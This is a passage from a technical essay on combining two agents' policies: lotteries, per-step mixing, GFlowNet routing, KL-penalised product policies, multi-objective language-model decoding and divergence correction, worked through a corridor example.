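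On the triangular board, the shares change less abruptly. C reaches the left middle square with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, so C's share there is 1/3. The probability of going left from that square is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By symmetry, the probability of going right from the other middle square is also 2/3. The piece therefore finishes in the centre a third of the time, as it did under C and under D.

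Hazan and colleagues point out that the corrected policy matches the lottery's visits but not necessarily its individual runs. For example, A might enter a crossroads from the north and leave to the west, while B enters from the south and leaves to the east. If the policy depends only on the current location, it leaves west half the time, whichever way it came in, and it uses each road as often as the lottery does. But if A scores only when a run includes both the north entrance and the west exit, its expected utility is 0.25 under this policy and 0.5 under the lottery. The formula for the return applies only when we can score each situation and action separately, and A's score here depends on a pair of them.

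An agent with a memory avoids this problem. It starts with odds of $q$ to $1-q$ that A is in control, and after each action it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to that action. Choosing each next action with the updated shares reproduces the lottery's runs exactly. It also removes the need to estimate $d_A$ and $d_B$, which may be hard in a large environment. But a single coin toss would achieve the same result more simply, and neither method uses the door.

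### Agents that sample instead of maximising

The corrected rule gives the same behaviour as adding the goals for one kind of agent, the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and it is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to that object's reward. A molecule with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would produce only the molecule with the higher reward.

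*Routing by Reaching* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines GFlowNets trained separately on different rewards. At each step, the method weights each network's choice by that network's probability of reaching the current, partly built object. The paper proves that this is exact for a weighted sum of rewards, meaning that the combined networks produce each finished object with probability proportional to that sum.

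The proof is short enough to sketch. Let network $i$ produce object $x$ with probability $p_i(x) = R_i(x)/Z_i$, where $R_i$ is its reward and $Z_i$ is the total reward of all objects. With priorities $\omega_i$, the summed reward is

$$\sum_i \omega_i R_i(x) = \sum_i \omega_i Z_i\, p_i(x).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the networks' probabilities, so sampling in proportion to the summed reward is the same as picking one network, with probability proportional to $\omega_i Z_i$, and letting it build the whole object. The corrected rule reproduces the distribution that results from any such random choice of network, including this one.

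We can check this in the corridor by treating the left end, the right end and the door as the three objects. A GFlowNet trained on A's utilities goes left with probability 1/1.8, or about 56%, and through the door with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. One trained on B's utilities does the same with right in place of left. A fair lottery between the two goes left 28% of the time, right 28% of the time and through the door 44% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the summed utilities, which are 1, 1 and 1.6, gives the same percentages.

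The door appears here because each network already used it when acting alone. If an option is 80% as good as the best one, a GFlowNet chooses it 80% as often, so its choices show how much each option is worth relative to the best, while a maximiser's choices show only which option is best.

Even so, the combined network isn't a compromise in the strict sense, because it does not maximise anything. Each party expects about 0.63 from it, compared with 0.8 from an agent that always takes the door. The odds of drawing B also depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all of B's rewards doubles $Z_B$, and therefore those odds, but leaves B's own network unchanged.

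Yoon and colleagues tested the rule on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, which is small enough for exact calculation. They combined two to five rewards with 128 sets of priorities each, and added up the differences between the actual and the intended probability of every cell. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The corrected rule scored 0.003 on average, whatever the number of rewards. When they left out the probabilities of reaching the current cell, the score was between 0.098 and 0.117. A score of 0.117 means about 6% of the probability is in the wrong cells. Two earlier methods, which train one network for all sets of priorities, scored between 0.017 and 0.048.

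The exact result no longer holds when the agents come closer to maximising. Researchers often raise the reward to a power before training so that the network concentrates on the best objects. With a power of 32, a network trained for A alone would use the door in fewer than one run in a thousand, as would any lottery between that network and B's. But a network trained on the 32nd power of the summed utilities would use the door more than a million times as often as it went left. As the power increases, sampling from the sum comes closer to always choosing the door, while drawing lots between the agents comes closer to always choosing one of the ends.

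For such powers, Yoon and colleagues offer an approximation that applies the power to the reach-weighted sum at every step. They tested it with a power of 32 on molecules built from up to nine fragments, with rewards for binding to an enzyme, ease of synthesis and similarity to known drugs. When they combined all three rewards, the best candidates had an average reward of 0.741, against 0.723 for one of the jointly trained networks. For binding and ease of synthesis alone, the approximation scored 0.836 and the jointly trained network 0.838. The approximation is useful for finding molecules, but no theorem guarantees that it serves each reward in proportion to its priority.

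### When taking turns does no harm

If a run has only one step, per-step mixing and the one-off lottery are the same. There are no earlier choices whose probabilities could multiply, so expected utility is linear in the action probabilities. The parties still get only a lottery between their favourite actions, so if the options include a good compromise that neither party ranks first, they miss it.

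The same holds for a long series of decisions if no decision affects what is possible later. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a problem with only one state. One action gives 3 to the first objective, another gives 3 to the second, and a third gives 1 to each. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, always taking the third action is worth 10 to each objective. Alternating between the first two is worth about 15.8 to one objective and 14.2 to the other, and tossing a fair coin between them at each step is worth 15 to each. Taking turns works well here because, unlike in the corridor, a step for one side does not undo a step for the other.

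Even when both agents do as well as possible at the same goal, mixing their actions is guaranteed to be safe only under a further condition. In *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner considers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. He proves that if several policies are optimal and the decision process is *unichain*, then an agent that picks any of their actions at each visit to a state is also optimal. He uses "unichain" in a strict sense, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows.

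Ortner shows why the condition matters with an example of two states, pictured here as a red room and a blue room. In either room, the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or toss a fair coin to choose the next room, for a reward of 0. The first agent stays in the red room and tosses the coin in the blue room. It soon reaches the red room and receives 1 at every step from then on, so its long-run average reward is 1. The second agent does the opposite and also averages 1. An agent that copies the first agent in the blue room and the second in the red room always tosses the coin and averages 0. If a fair draw decides which of the two agents to copy at each step, the average is 0.5.

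Each of the two agents behaves badly in one room, but this doesn't lower its long-run average reward because it soon leaves that room for good. Under Ortner's condition, the agent keeps returning to every state, so a bad choice anywhere would lower its average. An optimal policy therefore has no bad choices that a mixture could include. For runs of a fixed length, mixing is safe if both policies would be optimal from every situation at every step, including situations they never reach on their own.

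This guarantee does not hold for policies that are equally good but not optimal. Ortner gives a second example, in which the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and in each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One policy chooses the rewarded action only in the first state, and another chooses it only in the second, so both average 0.5. A policy that follows one of them in the first state and the other in the second averages either 1 or 0, depending on which it follows where.

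Neither of Ortner's theorems helps A and B, because they have different goals. A's policy is the worst possible one for B.

### The case for one-off lotteries

The one-off lottery at least gives each party a predictable share of what it could get alone, and research on reinforcement learning with several objectives supplies a better argument for it. Roijers and colleagues call the lottery a *mixture policy* and credit its use in this field to 2009 work by Vamplew and colleagues. They start with a list of deterministic policies (ones that don't randomise) that includes, for every set of priorities, at least one policy that maximises the weighted sum. Lotteries between neighbouring policies on the list then fill in the rest of the Pareto frontier.

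Lotteries save a planner a great deal of work, because the short list is then enough. Without them, it may need a separate policy for every trade-off somebody might want, including policies that change over time. The survey gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site, because it partly satisfies two clients. But if the mixed site is poor enough, choosing between the other two at random yields more of both minerals on average.

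The lottery may need only a few policies. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, for a class of problems in which runs end, a lottery among $d+1$ deterministic policies can match any policy's results on $d$ objectives, so two parties need at most three policies. In some problems the draw has to come at the start. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) considers a sensor problem with limits on long-run frequencies, in which different policies can settle into separate sets of states. Its optimal policy picks one set at random at the start, steers the system into it and follows a single deterministic policy from then on.

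The main objection is that a lottery gives both parties a chance of a good result, but only one of them gets it. In each run of the corridor, one party gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Roijers and colleagues mention that choosing between policies by coin toss may be inappropriate in clinical treatment. If the task repeats many times, the results will even out, but two AIs that merge once have no second run.

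When there are repeated runs, the parties can take turns instead of relying on luck. If A controls one run and B the next, each reaches its end once in every pair of runs. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of methods, called *steering*, that develop this idea by switching between deterministic policies over time. The choice of policy can depend on the rewards that each objective has received so far. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017), two steering algorithms performed substantially better than fixed deterministic policies. The turns must be long enough to achieve something, though. In a corridor without a deadline, turns of five steps would carry the body halfway to the left end and back to the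 start, over and over.

Lotteries and steering both depend on having the right policies to choose from. Roijers and colleagues warn that a lottery should use only policies that are neighbours on the frontier. In the corridor, the door policy lies between left and right, so those two are not neighbours. A and B cannot supply the door policy if each acts as it does alone. The survey's method includes that policy because the planner has already maximised weighted sums of the objectives.

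## Multiplying the two policies, and when that equals adding the goals

Lotteries and per-step mixing add the two agents' probabilities, so an option that either agent likes gets a large share. The *product policy* multiplies the probabilities, with the priorities as exponents, so an option gets a large share only if neither agent makes it very unlikely. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same policy. If the agents were trained in one particular way, common for language models, training a new agent on the weighted sum of their rewards would produce exactly the product policy.

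### Training with a charge for change

Developers who adapt a language model to people's preferences start from a working model, the *reference policy*, and train it to earn reward for good responses. A model that maximises reward alone can end up producing strange responses that the reward function overrates, so developers charge it for moving away from the reference. The usual charge is a price $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's own choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference's. If $\mu$ is the new policy and $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, training maximises

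$$J(\mu) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \mu(y)\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best $\mu$, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta\log\bigl(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute that into $J$, the reference cancels and we are left with

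$$J(\mu) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Each additional $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e$, or about 2.7, before rescaling.

Now suppose that A and B both come out of this procedure, with the same reference and the same $\beta$. Writing $\propto$ for "equal after rescaling", their product is

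$$\pi_A^{\,p}\,\pi_B^{\,1-p} \;\propto\; \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_A/\beta}\right)^{p}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_B/\beta}\right)^{1-p} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(pR_A+(1-p)R_B)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for the reward $pR_A + (1-p)R_B$, and computing it does not require knowing either reward function. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a method for language models on this idea. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) examines how far practical versions of it fall short.

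### The corridor as a single choice

We can test the identity by treating the corridor as one choice among left, right and the door. Suppose the reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/3 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Dividing A's utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8 by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives $e^{10}$, $e^0$ and $e^8$, or about 22,026, 1 and 2,981. Dividing each of these by their total gives A's policy.

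| Policy | Left | Right | Door | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.881 | 0.00004 | 0.119 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| B's | 0.00004 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.119 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Product, equal priorities | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With equal priorities, multiplying the policies means taking the square root of the product of each pair of probabilities. This gives $\sqrt{0.881 \times 0.00004}$, or about 0.006, for the left end and 0.119 for the door, twenty times as much. Training a fresh agent on the averaged utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give weights of $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^8$. Both sets of numbers rescale to the same three probabilities.

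The product chooses the door because these agents' policies still encode their utilities. A goes left about 7.4 times as often as it uses the door. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.2, the difference between A's utilities for the left end and the door. The priorities also have the same effect as they did for the summing agent. At $p = 0.8$, the product chooses left and the door equally often, and at $p = 0.9$ it goes left 73% of the time.

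Each party gets 0.77 rather than the full 0.8 because the product maximises the weighted sum of the goals minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The product is therefore a compromise between the two penalised goals. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 puts 99.5% of the probability on the door and gives each party just under 0.8.

The right kind of average depends on how training turned rewards into probabilities. A GFlowNet's probabilities are proportional to its rewards, so adding rewards means adding probabilities. With a KL penalty, the logarithm of a probability rises in proportion to the reward, so adding rewards means adding logarithms. Shi and colleagues give the corresponding rule for a family of penalties.

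The plain arithmetic average is exact if training subtracts a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the squared relative change in each probability, averaged over the reference's choices. The optimal probabilities then rise linearly with the reward, as long as none of them reaches zero. In the corridor with $\beta = 1$, A goes left 47% of the time, right 13% and through the door 40%. Averaging this with B's mirror image gives 30%, 30% and 40%, which is the optimum for the averaged utilities. But the equality holds only if the agents stay close to random. If $\beta$ is below 0.6, A never goes right and the average is no longer exact.

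### What has to be the same

For multiplying the policies to equal adding the goals, the two agents need the same reference. If B had started from a model that used the door only 1% of the time and otherwise chose evenly between the ends, the product's share for the door would fall from 0.909 to 0.588 with both parties' utilities unchanged, because B's starting habits would affect the product as preferences do. Two fine-tuned versions of one language model can meet this condition, but two AIs that different organisations built from scratch generally cannot.

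They also need the same $\beta$. If A was trained with $\beta = 0.1$ and B with $\beta = 0.5$, a product with equal priorities behaves as if A's priority were 5/6. That is past the boundary at 0.8, so the merged agent goes left more often (54%) than through the door (45%). Multiplying A's utility by five would have the same effect, so the product also depends on how each utility is scaled, and utilities have no common scale. An engineer who knows both values of $\beta$ can adjust the exponents to compensate, but those values can't be determined from the policies alone.

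The most fragile assumption is that training reached the exact optimum. Small errors in each policy can become large errors in the product, as an example from Kurennoy and colleagues illustrates. There are three options: A's favourite, B's favourite and a third that both parties rate worst. If training were perfect, each agent would choose its own favourite 99% of the time, the other's favourite 1% of the time and the bad option once in a million. Suppose that each agent instead has the two small probabilities the wrong way round. With $\beta = 0.1$, this mistake lowers each agent's own penalised score by less than 0.01, so a developer might never notice it. But the product now chooses the bad option 83% of the time, when the correct figure is about five in a million. (They built the example to prove a limit on every rule that sees only the policies.)

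The product depends on the probabilities the agents give to options they almost never choose, and training does little to make those probabilities accurate. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the product's error is at most a weighted average of the agents' errors, each multiplied by an amplification factor. An agent's factor is the largest ratio, over all options, of the product's probability to the agent's own. In the corridor, A's factor is about 1,100, because A goes right in 0.004% of runs and the product does so in 4.5%.

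Finally, every option that is possible for one agent must be possible for the other. If A never goes right, the product will never go right, whatever B's priority, unless A's priority is zero. The method fails when two fully deterministic agents choose different options. If A's probabilities are 1, 0 and 0 and B's are 0, 1 and 0, the product is zero for all three options and cannot be rescaled to sum to 1.

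As $\beta$ shrinks, the product gets closer to the best compromise, but the evidence it depends on becomes too small to measure from behaviour and disappears at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 0.01$, each agent uses the door about once in 500 million runs, while the product uses it in all but about two runs in ten trillion.

Even when none of the training conditions holds, the product is the policy with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the agents' policies, provided the agents have some option in common. Kurennoy and colleagues call this the *consensus objective*. It measures agreement with what the agents do, which is the same as agreement with their goals only if the training conditions hold.

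### Combining language models one token at a time

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *multi-objective decoding*, a method from Shi and colleagues, a developer first trains one model for each objective, then runs all the models side by side to write a response. At each step, the method raises each model's probability for a candidate token to the power of that objective's priority, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product. This amounts to picking the token with the highest weighted average of the models' raw scores.

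With multi-objective decoding, a user can change the priorities at any time without further training. The standard alternative is to train a new model on the weighted reward for each set of priorities. Multi-objective decoding needs only one model per objective. These models can differ in size and design as long as they divide text into the same tokens, but they must all be in memory at once.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining them in pairs with the decoding method gave better trade-offs than averaging their parameters. Retraining on the weighted reward did better for harmlessness and humour together, but took more computation. For summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the decoding method generally did better than both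 alternatives. Other models scored the outputs, and Shi and colleagues concede that higher rewards alone don't show that a method is better, because models can over-optimise a reward.

They also combined three models with different aims, such as safety, coding and general user preference. Two had 13 billion parameters. The third had 7 billion and had learned only from example responses, without any penalised training. The best combination reduced toxic output on a standard test almost to zero and improved results on coding, mathematics and reasoning by 7.9% to 33.3%. The derivation gives no guarantee in such a case, so this is evidence that the method can be useful outside the conditions that justify it.

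Even when all the training conditions hold, the identity does not fully justify the method, because the identity applies to whole responses, while the method multiplies probabilities token by token. Shi and colleagues work token by token to save computation and say that this reduces performance only slightly.

### Agreement now, disagreement later

Kurennoy and colleagues show with a two-token example that the step can change the result. Two models have equal priorities. Both choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. The second token is − or +. After a 0, both models choose each option with probability 1/2. After a 1, the first model chooses − with probability 0.9 and the second chooses + with probability 0.9.

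| Response | First model | Second model | Square root of the product | Whole-response product | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0 + | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 − | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 1 + | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 5/16 |

The whole-response product is uniform, so it begins with a 1 with probability 1/2. The token-by-token product begins with a 1 with probability 5/8, because both models assign that probability to a 1 at the first token and multiplying two identical policies changes nothing.

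The results differ because the token-by-token method rescales too early. After a 1, the square roots of the products for − and + are each $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, so they sum to only 0.6. After a 0, they sum to 1. The whole-response product includes this loss, which makes the two branches equal, since 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8 × 1. The token-by-token method chooses the first token and then rescales 0.6 to 1, so the loss never affects that choice.

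Suppose the reference is uniform and $\beta$ is 1. The models' policies are then optimal if every response that starts with 0 has a reward of 0 for both models, and each response that starts with 1 has a reward of about 1.1 for one model and −1.1 for the other. The summed reward is therefore 0 for all four responses. Each model alone is more likely to start with 1 because it will then usually choose the response with the higher reward for it. The combined policy does not reliably choose either model's higher-reward response, but its first-token probabilities still reflect what each model would do alone.

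The consequences are worse if the corridor is changed slightly so that both prizes are at the end of a single passage, with A getting 1 in one room and B getting 1 in another. The door at the start still gives each party 0.8. If the reference policy tosses a fair coin at both choices and $\beta$ is 0.1, each agent enters the passage with probability 0.79. The step-by-step product enters with the same probability but then picks a room at random, so each party gets 0.56 on average. The product over whole runs goes through the door 95% of the time and gives each party an average of 0.79. With a smaller $\beta$, the step-by-step product enters the passage almost every time, and each party gets about 0.5 on average, no better than tossing a coin between the agents.

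### Correcting the product, and what it costs

To choose the first token correctly, a model would have to add up the shared probability of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for responses of ordinary length. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that others proposed in 2024 and that requires less computation. It generates several complete responses with the token-by-token method and then chooses among them.

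At every step, the method records the sum of the multiplied probabilities before rescaling. The sum is 1 if the models agree exactly and smaller if they don't. Multiplying the sums along a response gives a score $\rho$. In the example, $\rho$ is 1 for both responses that start with 0 and 0.6 for both that start with 1. The whole-response product equals the token-by-token product times $\rho$, rescaled, so $\rho$ is enough to make the correction.

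The selection rule is a standard statistical procedure called *Metropolis-Hastings*. It starts with the first response and considers the others one at a time. A new response replaces the current one if its $\rho$ is higher. If its $\rho$ is lower, it does so with probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the current one. In the example, considering one additional response reduces the probability of starting with a 1 from 5/8 to 17/32, close to the target of 16/32. The paper proves that, for any number of responses, this rule gets at least as close to the target as the common alternative of drawing one response with probability proportional to $\rho$. Always choosing the response with the highest $\rho$ can be worse than making no correction.

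On small artificial problems where exact calculation is possible, one additional response removed between 70% and 95% of the average error. The rule was then tested on 1,319 school mathematics problems with two versions of a small Gemma 4 model, one trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. With equal priorities, the results were as follows.

| Responses generated | Accuracy | Tokens in the chosen response | Tokens generated in total |
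|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 88.9% | 292 | 292 |
| 3 | 90.1% | 272 | 874 |
| 17 | 90.2% | 264 | 4,956 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first two additional responses. Generating three responses took only 16% to 20% longer than generating one, because a graphics processor can generate them in parallel. For someone who cares mainly about accuracy, taking the most common answer among the 17 is better. It was right 91.3% of the time, though with longer responses.

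The results were mixed for conversations, where the models' objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness and other models again did the scoring. With 17 responses, the correction made the chosen responses less helpful and more harmless at every set of priorities. The weighted score fell when helpfulness had a priority of 0.5 or 0.75, and at 0.25 the change was too small to be sure of its direction. The theory permits this because the correction favours responses on which the models disagree less, and the guarantee covers only the penalised objective for fully optimised models. For imperfectly trained models, the paper constructs a case in which every additional response moves the result further from the parties' true optimum.

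Long responses are a more basic obstacle, because no selection rule can return a response that the token-by-token method never generated. If we join $N$ copies of the two-token example, the number of responses we need to generate grows roughly as $e^{0.032N}$. That is about 25 for 100 copies and about ten million for 500 copies, or just 1,000 tokens of text. Even with that many responses, about half of the probability remains misplaced when $N$ is large, whatever the selection rule. Real models may disagree less often than these two, but the number still grows exponentially whenever small disagreements keep accumulating.

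### Over-optimistic action values

Robotics researchers met the same difficulty earlier in a different form. Many control systems store an *action value* for each action, which estimates the best return that can follow it. A natural way to merge two such agents is to average their action values. If the agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action value, averaging the values is the same as multiplying their policies at each step.

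In the passage with two rooms, averaging the two agents' values goes wrong because it assumes that both best returns can be had at once. Leaving the penalty aside, A values entering the passage at 1 because it would then walk into its own room, and B values entering at 1 because it would walk into the other. The average is 1, which is higher than the 0.8 for the door. But a single agent can visit only one room, so if it gives A and B equal priority, entering the passage is worth only 0.5.

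In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. They proved that averaging two such agents' values never gives values that are too low, and they proved a limit on how much too high the values can be. The limit adds up a measure of how little the two policies overlap, along whichever future course makes them differ most. If the policies agree everywhere, the average is exact. For two different deterministic policies, the measure is infinite and the limit doesn't restrict the error, which is why they recommend combining agents that keep some randomness.

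Their experiments used goals that a single agent can achieve together. In a simulation, one agent learned to push a cylinder to one line and another learned to push it to a perpendicular line. Averaging their action values produced an agent that pushed the cylinder to where the lines cross, although one of the original agents never left it near that point. On a real robot arm, one policy stacked Lego blocks and another avoided an obstacle. With the obstacle in the way, the stacking policy succeeded in three of ten trials, the avoidance policy in none, and the combined policy in all ten.

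These goals were easy to combine because each agent was indifferent to much of what the other cared about. The cylinder could come to rest anywhere along its line, and an agent that chose the resting place at random let the other agent determine it. A and B are not indifferent between the two ends of the corridor.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) tested harder cases and found a way to remove the excess. On an eight-by-eight grid, averaged values worked well when one agent wanted to go left and the other wanted to go up. When one wanted to go left and the other right, the merged agent failed to commit to a direction, much like the body under per-step mixing. In a third type of task, which the paper called "tricky", each agent had its own squares in one corner, worth 1 to that agent and nothing to the other, and a shared area in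 another corner gave both 0.75. Both agents headed for the first corner, and so did the merged agent.

The repair is to subtract the excess. If $p$ is A's priority, the correct value is

$$Q_p^*(s,a) = p\,Q_A(s,a) + (1-p)\,Q_B(s,a) - C_p(s,a),$$

where the *divergence correction* $C_p(s,a)$ measures how much the two policies will disagree after action $a$ in situation $s$. In the passage, the only later choice is between the rooms. With the penalty included, the averaged value of entering is 0.93. The square roots of the multiplied probabilities for the two rooms sum to 0.0135, and the correction is $-\beta$ times the logarithm of that, or 0.43. The corrected value is 0.50, so the door at 0.8 wins. In longer problems, the correction at each step also includes the corrections for later steps, and an agent can learn it from experience in the same way that it learns action values.

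Hunt and colleagues tested this correction on four simulated bodies with tricky rewards: a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". With the correction, the merged agents went to the shared target in all four cases. With plain averaging, they mostly ended up at one original agent's own target or did not settle on a good course. Another method, which rates each action by how well the better of the two agents' existing policies would do afterward, did well with the ball and the ant but poorly with the moving point. It can fail when the best joint plan resembles neither agent's own plan, and it requires observing both rewards during training.

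Learning the correction requires the two policies and experience of the environment, but not access to the rewards. An engineer has to train it separately for each pair of agents, across the range of priorities, and it is much harder to estimate for more than two agents. A simpler version learns the correction only for equal priorities and scales it by $4p(1-p)$ for others. This did almost as well, except with the moving point. Merging the policies with a correction therefore requires extra training, though it may still take less computation than training a new agent.

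Kurennoy and colleagues point out that the quantity missing from token-by-token products is the language-model counterpart of this correction. They also show how to use an estimate of it during generation, so that later disagreement affects the choice of even the first token. The Metropolis-Hastings rule can then correct the remaining error. A poor estimate can produce worse initial responses than no estimate, and the rule must then correct for this using the same limited set of candidates.

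## What two agents' behaviour leaves out about their goals

A goes left in every run of the corridor because the left end is worth 1 to it and the door only 0.8. If the door were worth 0.2, A would still go left and B would still go to its own end, but the right compromise would change. At equal priorities, an agent that adds the utilities should take the door if it is worth 0.8 to each party but not if it is worth 0.2, because either end scores 0.5. The compromise depends on how much each agent values an option that neither ever takes, and that value can't be inferred from the policy of an agent that always picks its favourite.

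This is why lotteries and per-step mixing never used the door, and the product policy used it only while A and B sometimes did.

### Four options and two fixed policies

Shi and colleagues give an example in which no rule for combining policies can succeed. Two agents choose among four options, and their training doesn't penalise either one for always picking its favourite.

| Option | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Average |
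|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 or 0 | the same | 1/2 or 0 |
| 4 | 0 or 1/2 | the same | 0 or 1/2 |

In one version of the example, both agents rate option 3 at 1/2 and option 4 at 0. In the other, they rate option 3 at 0 and option 4 at 1/2. In both versions, the first agent always chooses option 1 and the second always chooses option 2. If the agents have equal priority, the best joint choice is option 3 in the first version and option 4 in the second.

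A rule that takes only the two policies as input must give the same answer in both versions. Suppose it chooses option 3 with probability $x$ and option 4 with probability $y$. It gives $x/2$ in one version and $y/2$ in the other, and since $x + y$ is at most 1, one of these is at most 1/4, while the best option gives 1/2. Tossing a coin between options 3 and 4 guarantees 1/4, but only someone who already knew that the compromise was one of those two would think to do this.

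Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 changes neither policy but raises the shortfall from at least 1/4 to at least 250. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this for any merging rule that uses the agents' policies, their reference policy and the priorities. If there are at least four options and training lacks a suitable penalty, then for any shortfall, however large, there are reward functions for which each agent is optimal and the merged agent still falls short by that much. In the proof, the good compromise is whichever of the remaining options the merged agent chooses least often, so with 100 such options, the merged agent chooses it at most 1% of the time.

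### Penalties that keep every option alive

These penalties depend on the ratio between an option's new probability and its probability under the reference policy. The theorem covers all such penalties except *barrier functions*, whose slope becomes infinitely steep as the ratio approaches zero. With a barrier function, when an option's probability is close enough to zero, reducing it further increases the penalty by more per unit than any finite reward can offset. The agent therefore keeps using every option at least occasionally, and how often depends on the reward.

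The KL penalty acts as a barrier that keeps the probability of every available action above zero, while the squared penalty, under which plain averaging of probabilities can be exact, lets probabilities reach zero. Suppose that A trains with $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference that chooses evenly among left, right and the door. With the squared penalty, A goes left in every run for any door worth up to 0.85. With the KL penalty, A uses the door in 1.8% of runs if it is worth 0.8, and in about one run in nine million if it is worth 0.2, so an engineer could in principle tell these two values apart from A's behaviour.

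Shi and colleagues conclude that developers should not use penalties without a barrier. Their theorem doesn't quite support this, because it shows only that such a penalty fails for some rewards and some values of $\beta$. In the corridor with $\beta = 1$, the squared penalty did not fail.

### The scale, and a gap that does less harm

Even if we knew how A ranks every option and every lottery between options, we wouldn't know the scale of its utilities. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten doesn't change what A does, but it can make the merged agent go left instead of using the door.

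Whether a gap like this matters depends on what we want the utilities for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) calls an ambiguity tolerable if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Not knowing the scale of A's utility is tolerable if we only want to copy A, but not if we want to add A's utility to B's.

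Another well-known ambiguity, *potential shaping*, turns out to be tolerable for both purposes. Give every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, with a score of 0 wherever a run ends, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards (1 in the corridor). Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for the score of the starting situation, so the agent ranks all policies as before. If shaping has altered both A's and B's rewards, the weighted sum is altered only by shaping with the score $p\,\Phi_A + (1-p)\,\Phi_B$, and the summing agent's choices don't change either.

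This holds as long as the merged agent acts in the environment where we observed the founders. Suppose that A in fact receives its reward in instalments:

- Each of its first nine choices of "left" earns 0.1, and each choice of "right" loses 0.1.
- On the tenth step, A gives back 0.1 for every step it stands to the left of the start, or recovers 0.1 for every step to the right.
- Reaching the left end still earns 1, and the door still earns 0.8.

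Ten steps left still earn a total of 1, as 0.9 and then 1 − 0.9, and the total for every other run is also unchanged. But the two versions of A behave differently in a corridor where the floor is so slippery that A can only run on the spot, and where a door locks after the first step. The original A goes through the door for 0.8, while the A with instalments stays in the corridor and collects 0.9 for running on the spot. Watching A in the first corridor would never have shown which version we had, and we would need to know that to build a merged agent for new surroundings.

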